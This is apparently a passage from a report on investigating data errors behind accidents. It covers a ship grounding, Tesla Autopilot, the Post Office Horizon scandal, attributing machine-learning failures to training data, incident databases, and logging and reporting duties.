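The master had told the second officer to plot the ship's position every five minutes on this stretch, but the officer kept plotting it every 15. After the grounding, he added two invented positions to the paper chart, for 15:05 and 15:10, to make it look as though he had followed the order. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch says its investigators often find such alterations.

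The chart also contained an honest mistake. At 15:15 the officer wrote the correct satellite position in the log but plotted it a mile too far south. The surviving log and chart show that he made the error when copying the position from one to the other. Investigators thought he had very likely plotted the ship where he believed it to be.

He was wrong because wind and tide were pushing the ship almost due north at 3.1 knots. The ship was north of its planned track of 283 degrees, and he was steering 267 degrees to get back to it. If the ship was moving through the water at 11 knots, its actual course was about 282 degrees, almost parallel to the planned track.

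The officer had several chances to notice that the ship was off its planned track. A buoy that should have been on the right was on the left, and the radar showed the deviation. The echo sounder gave no alarm, almost certainly because the ship drifted sideways onto the sand. A correct plot at 15:15 would have left him six minutes to turn or stop, which might have been enough.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's collection includes the case because the ship had sailed with out-of-date charts. The investigators attributed the grounding mainly to distraction, poor planning and too few people on the bridge. The officer spent long periods of his watch correcting the charts and preparing the route, which distracted him so much that he missed a turn. The investigators do not suggest that the charts misplaced the sand, and the master had already noticed that the route passed close to it. Current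 charts would have given the officer less to do, but he would still have had to work on the unfinished passage plan.

### Whether correct data would have changed the outcome

RAIB calls something a factor without qualification only if the evidence shows that it was present and directly relevant. Testing relevance by correcting one item at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a patient should receive 10 milligrams of a drug, and anything above 20 is dangerous. A wrong body weight triples the dose, and so does a wrong drug concentration, so the patient receives 90 milligrams. Correcting either error alone still leaves a dangerous dose of 30 milligrams. An investigator who tested the errors separately would conclude that neither mattered, even though correcting both would have prevented the overdose. Investigators therefore need to test suspected errors together as well as separately.

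*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) raises a more general objection to tracing one error through a system. Drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, it argues that describing accidents as chains of events tends to isolate technical faults and operator errors and overlook the conditions that made them dangerous. One of its examples is the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a lorry crossing the road in Florida in 2016 while Autopilot was steering. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB agreed that Autopilot could not recognise the lorry, but also found that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use it in ways the manufacturer warned against.

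An investigator who stopped after finding that the system had not recognised the lorry might recommend only adding more pictures of lorries to the training data. That risk is a good reason to continue the investigation after finding the data error, but it doesn't justify failing to look for the error.

### Post Office Horizon

In the cases so far, independent investigators could ask for the records. But when the British Post Office accused postmasters of stealing from their own branches, the postmasters had to rely on the Post Office itself for the records.

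In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The public inquiry's first volume, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* (2025), finds that software faults sometimes made branch accounts show losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded that postmasters repay these losses, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and many thousands were wrongly held responsible for losses. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and some are said to have been driven to suicide. Lloyd's Press Association report, *Post Office scandal*, puts the number wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

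The original fault was in the software, not in the data postmasters entered. Suppose a customer deposits £500 and a bug records the deposit twice. The accounts will show £1,000 from the transaction, but the branch will hold only £500. The postmaster will appear to owe £500 despite having made no mistake. The false balance is a data error, and treating it as proof of theft misuses the data.

To show this, the postmaster would need the detailed record of transactions and a list of known bugs, both of which Fujitsu held. When Alan Bates and about 550 other claimants sued the Post Office, it resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused apparent shortfalls.

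In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew to the people it prosecuted. When it prosecuted Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, the Post Office had not obtained the detailed transaction records and had no proof of an actual loss. The judgment quotes a lawyer's note from 2013 about an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings on Horizon's problems.

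The law made the missing records more damaging. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and someone who cannot obtain the logs will struggle to produce that evidence. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing this rule.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. The detailed evidence has not yet been published. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), says in his 8 July statement, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the remaining five volumes will be published together and that the work will take some months more.

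Compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In the same announcement, the department offered an independent review to postmasters whose claims failed for lack of evidence and promised to investigate the software that branches used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, was in use from 1992 to 2000, so investigators will be looking for records more than 25 years old.

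Horizon is a borderline safety case because it controlled no machinery and people were harmed by debts, prosecutions and prison sentences rather than by an accident. The harm is still among the best documented of any data failure, and the problem of access to data also arises after physical accidents. A nurse blamed for an overdose may depend on the hospital and the pump's manufacturer for the log that shows what she entered.

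### Why attribution is harder with machine learning

An investigator can often trace a wrong runway coordinate to one entry, but a model's wrong answer usually comes from many examples. Suppose a car fails to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, and the training data contains 60 similar images. Annotators labelled 20 correctly as "pedestrian" and 40 wrongly as "not a pedestrian". In a very simple model, the score for "pedestrian" would be the proportion of similar images with that label, 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. If the car reacts only to scores of 0.5 or more, it will not react to her.

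Correcting one label raises the score to only 0.35, so no single wrong label made the difference. Correcting any ten of the 40 raises it to 0.5, which is just enough, so no particular ten caused the accident. The investigator can say only that the wrong labels contributed as a group.

An error may also have no clear point of entry. Dobbe describes models that predict where crime will occur. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. The next model is trained on those arrests and predicts more crime in the same places, so police patrol them even more. The data as a whole becomes increasingly distorted, even if each arrest record is accurate.

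The evidence is also less stable and more scattered. Developers may have relabelled the dataset and replaced the model several times before an investigation begins. A hospital that buys a model may have the patient's record and the model's score, while the supplier holds the training data and its subcontractor holds the annotators' instructions. Unless contracts require each party to keep and share these records, the hospital may be unable to find out why the score was wrong.

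### Replaying, retraining and estimating influence

The cheapest method is to replay the recorded inputs through the model. Changing one thing at a time helps to locate the fault.

| Replay | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Recorded inputs, same model and settings | If the wrong answer does not recur, something is missing from the records |
| Corrected inputs, same model and settings | If the answer becomes right, the live data was at fault |
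| Recorded inputs, previous version of the model | If the answer becomes right, an update introduced the fault |
| Recorded inputs, model retrained on corrected data | If the answer becomes right, the training data probably contributed |

Replay requires the inputs as the model received them, after every conversion. It is also less reliable after the point where the system would have behaved differently. If new software brakes two seconds earlier, the car's cameras would have recorded a different scene from then on, so the original recording no longer applies. Investigators then need a simulation, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

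Retraining gives the most direct evidence about training data, but training involves chance. Developers usually start from random values and present the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can differ on a difficult image, and one retrained model proves little. Suppose 18 of 20 models trained on the original labels miss the woman with the bicycle, but only three of 20 trained on corrected labels do. The wrong labels would then have raised the chance of a miss from about 15% to 90%. This is strong evidence that they contributed, though investigators still couldn't tell what the model in the car would have done with correct labels. For a very large model, even one retraining may cost too much.

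Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, with less computation than retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning. The method estimates how much removing the example would change the model's weights, and how much the model's answer changes with the weights. In a model with a single weight, suppose that removing an example would lower the weight by 0.002, and that the score rises by 5 for each unit the weight falls. Removing the example would then raise the score by about 0.01.

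The estimate assumes that small changes add up in a regular way, which is often untrue of large neural networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom report much better predictions of the effect of removing part of the training data. Their method calculates this effect through every step of the original training run, so an investigator can use it only if the developer kept the exact data, the order in which the model received it, the code and the random settings.

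Influence scores are best used to find suspicious examples for people to inspect. A high score does not mean that an example is wrong, since a correct but unusual image can have more influence than a mislabelled one.

### What public records can show

Public records are a poor source for counting how often data contributes to AI accidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from the news. It is useful for finding cases and showing that a kind of failure has happened before, but journalists rarely have access to training data or logs. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme for classifying the database's incidents by technical cause, in which annotators can mark a cause as known or potential.

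American companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving systems to the road safety regulator since 2021. The reports give the place, vehicle and injuries, but companies can withhold the narrative as confidential business information. The regulator warns that the figures are not adjusted for distance driven, so they do not give a crash rate. A report that a car hit a pole doesn't show whether a labelling error, a map error or a software bug caused the crash.

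Medical device reports come closer to identifying data as a cause. Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi examined 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration in *More than algorithms* (2023). They found that problems with the data going into machine learning devices contributed to 82% of the events. This figure covers data supplied during use, such as images, and doesn't measure how many devices had errors in their training data. It also covers only reported events, and hospitals are more likely to report an obviously bad image than a plausible wrong answer. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging the safety of these devices.

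Other recent work uses "cause" in a different sense. Hadan and colleagues classified 202 privacy and ethical incidents in *Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) and attributed many of them to poor organisational decisions and failures to comply with the law. MIT's AI Risk Repository sorts causes by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. A mislabelled image could fall under several of these headings, so adding up the categories would not give the number of data errors.

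Even a study with a category for data needs two people to classify the incidents independently. Suppose each of them attributes 20 of 100 incidents to data, but they agree on only ten. They also agree that 70 incidents did not involve data, so their overall agreement is 80%, which sounds good. By chance alone they would agree on 68%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the greatest possible improvement:

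(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result is too low for the study to report "20% of incidents" as a measurement.

### Records to keep and duties to report

An organisation has to decide what to record before an accident happens. For a machine learning system, the minimum is as follows.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
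|---|---|
| Inputs as received and as converted, with accurate times | Was the live data wrong? |
| Outputs, alerts and the actions that followed | Who relied on the answer? |
| Version of the model, settings and conversion program | What was actually running? |
| Copy of the training and test data, with the history of labels | When did an error enter? |
| Training code, order of examples and random settings | Can anyone reproduce the model? |
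| Complaints, known faults and manual corrections | Who already knew? |

Storage limits what a system can keep. A camera that takes ten one-megabyte images a second produces 36 gigabytes an hour, so a car might keep only the latest minute, which takes up 600 megabytes, and save it after a collision. But a car that does not detect a collision will not save the recording, so a person also needs to be able to save it. The GEST event log had the opposite weakness, because it was kept only if somebody asked for it.

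Medical images and recordings of streets also contain personal data, so organisations need to limit who can see them and for how long. People accused on the basis of the records, and their experts, should have access to the relevant parts.

Reporting duties depend on the industry and the country. These are some of the main ones for systems that use AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
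| US crash reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles | Five days for the most serious crashes |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Usually 30 days; five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; ten after a death; two for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
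| California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply. It requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, a safeguard that the Cambrian line lacked.

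The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be enough after a crash, because people notice a crash immediately. It would not have helped the postmasters, who began to complain soon after the Post Office introduced Horizon but waited until 2019 for a court to confirm that the system was at fault. When somebody disputes a record, the organisation should keep the related logs until the dispute is over.
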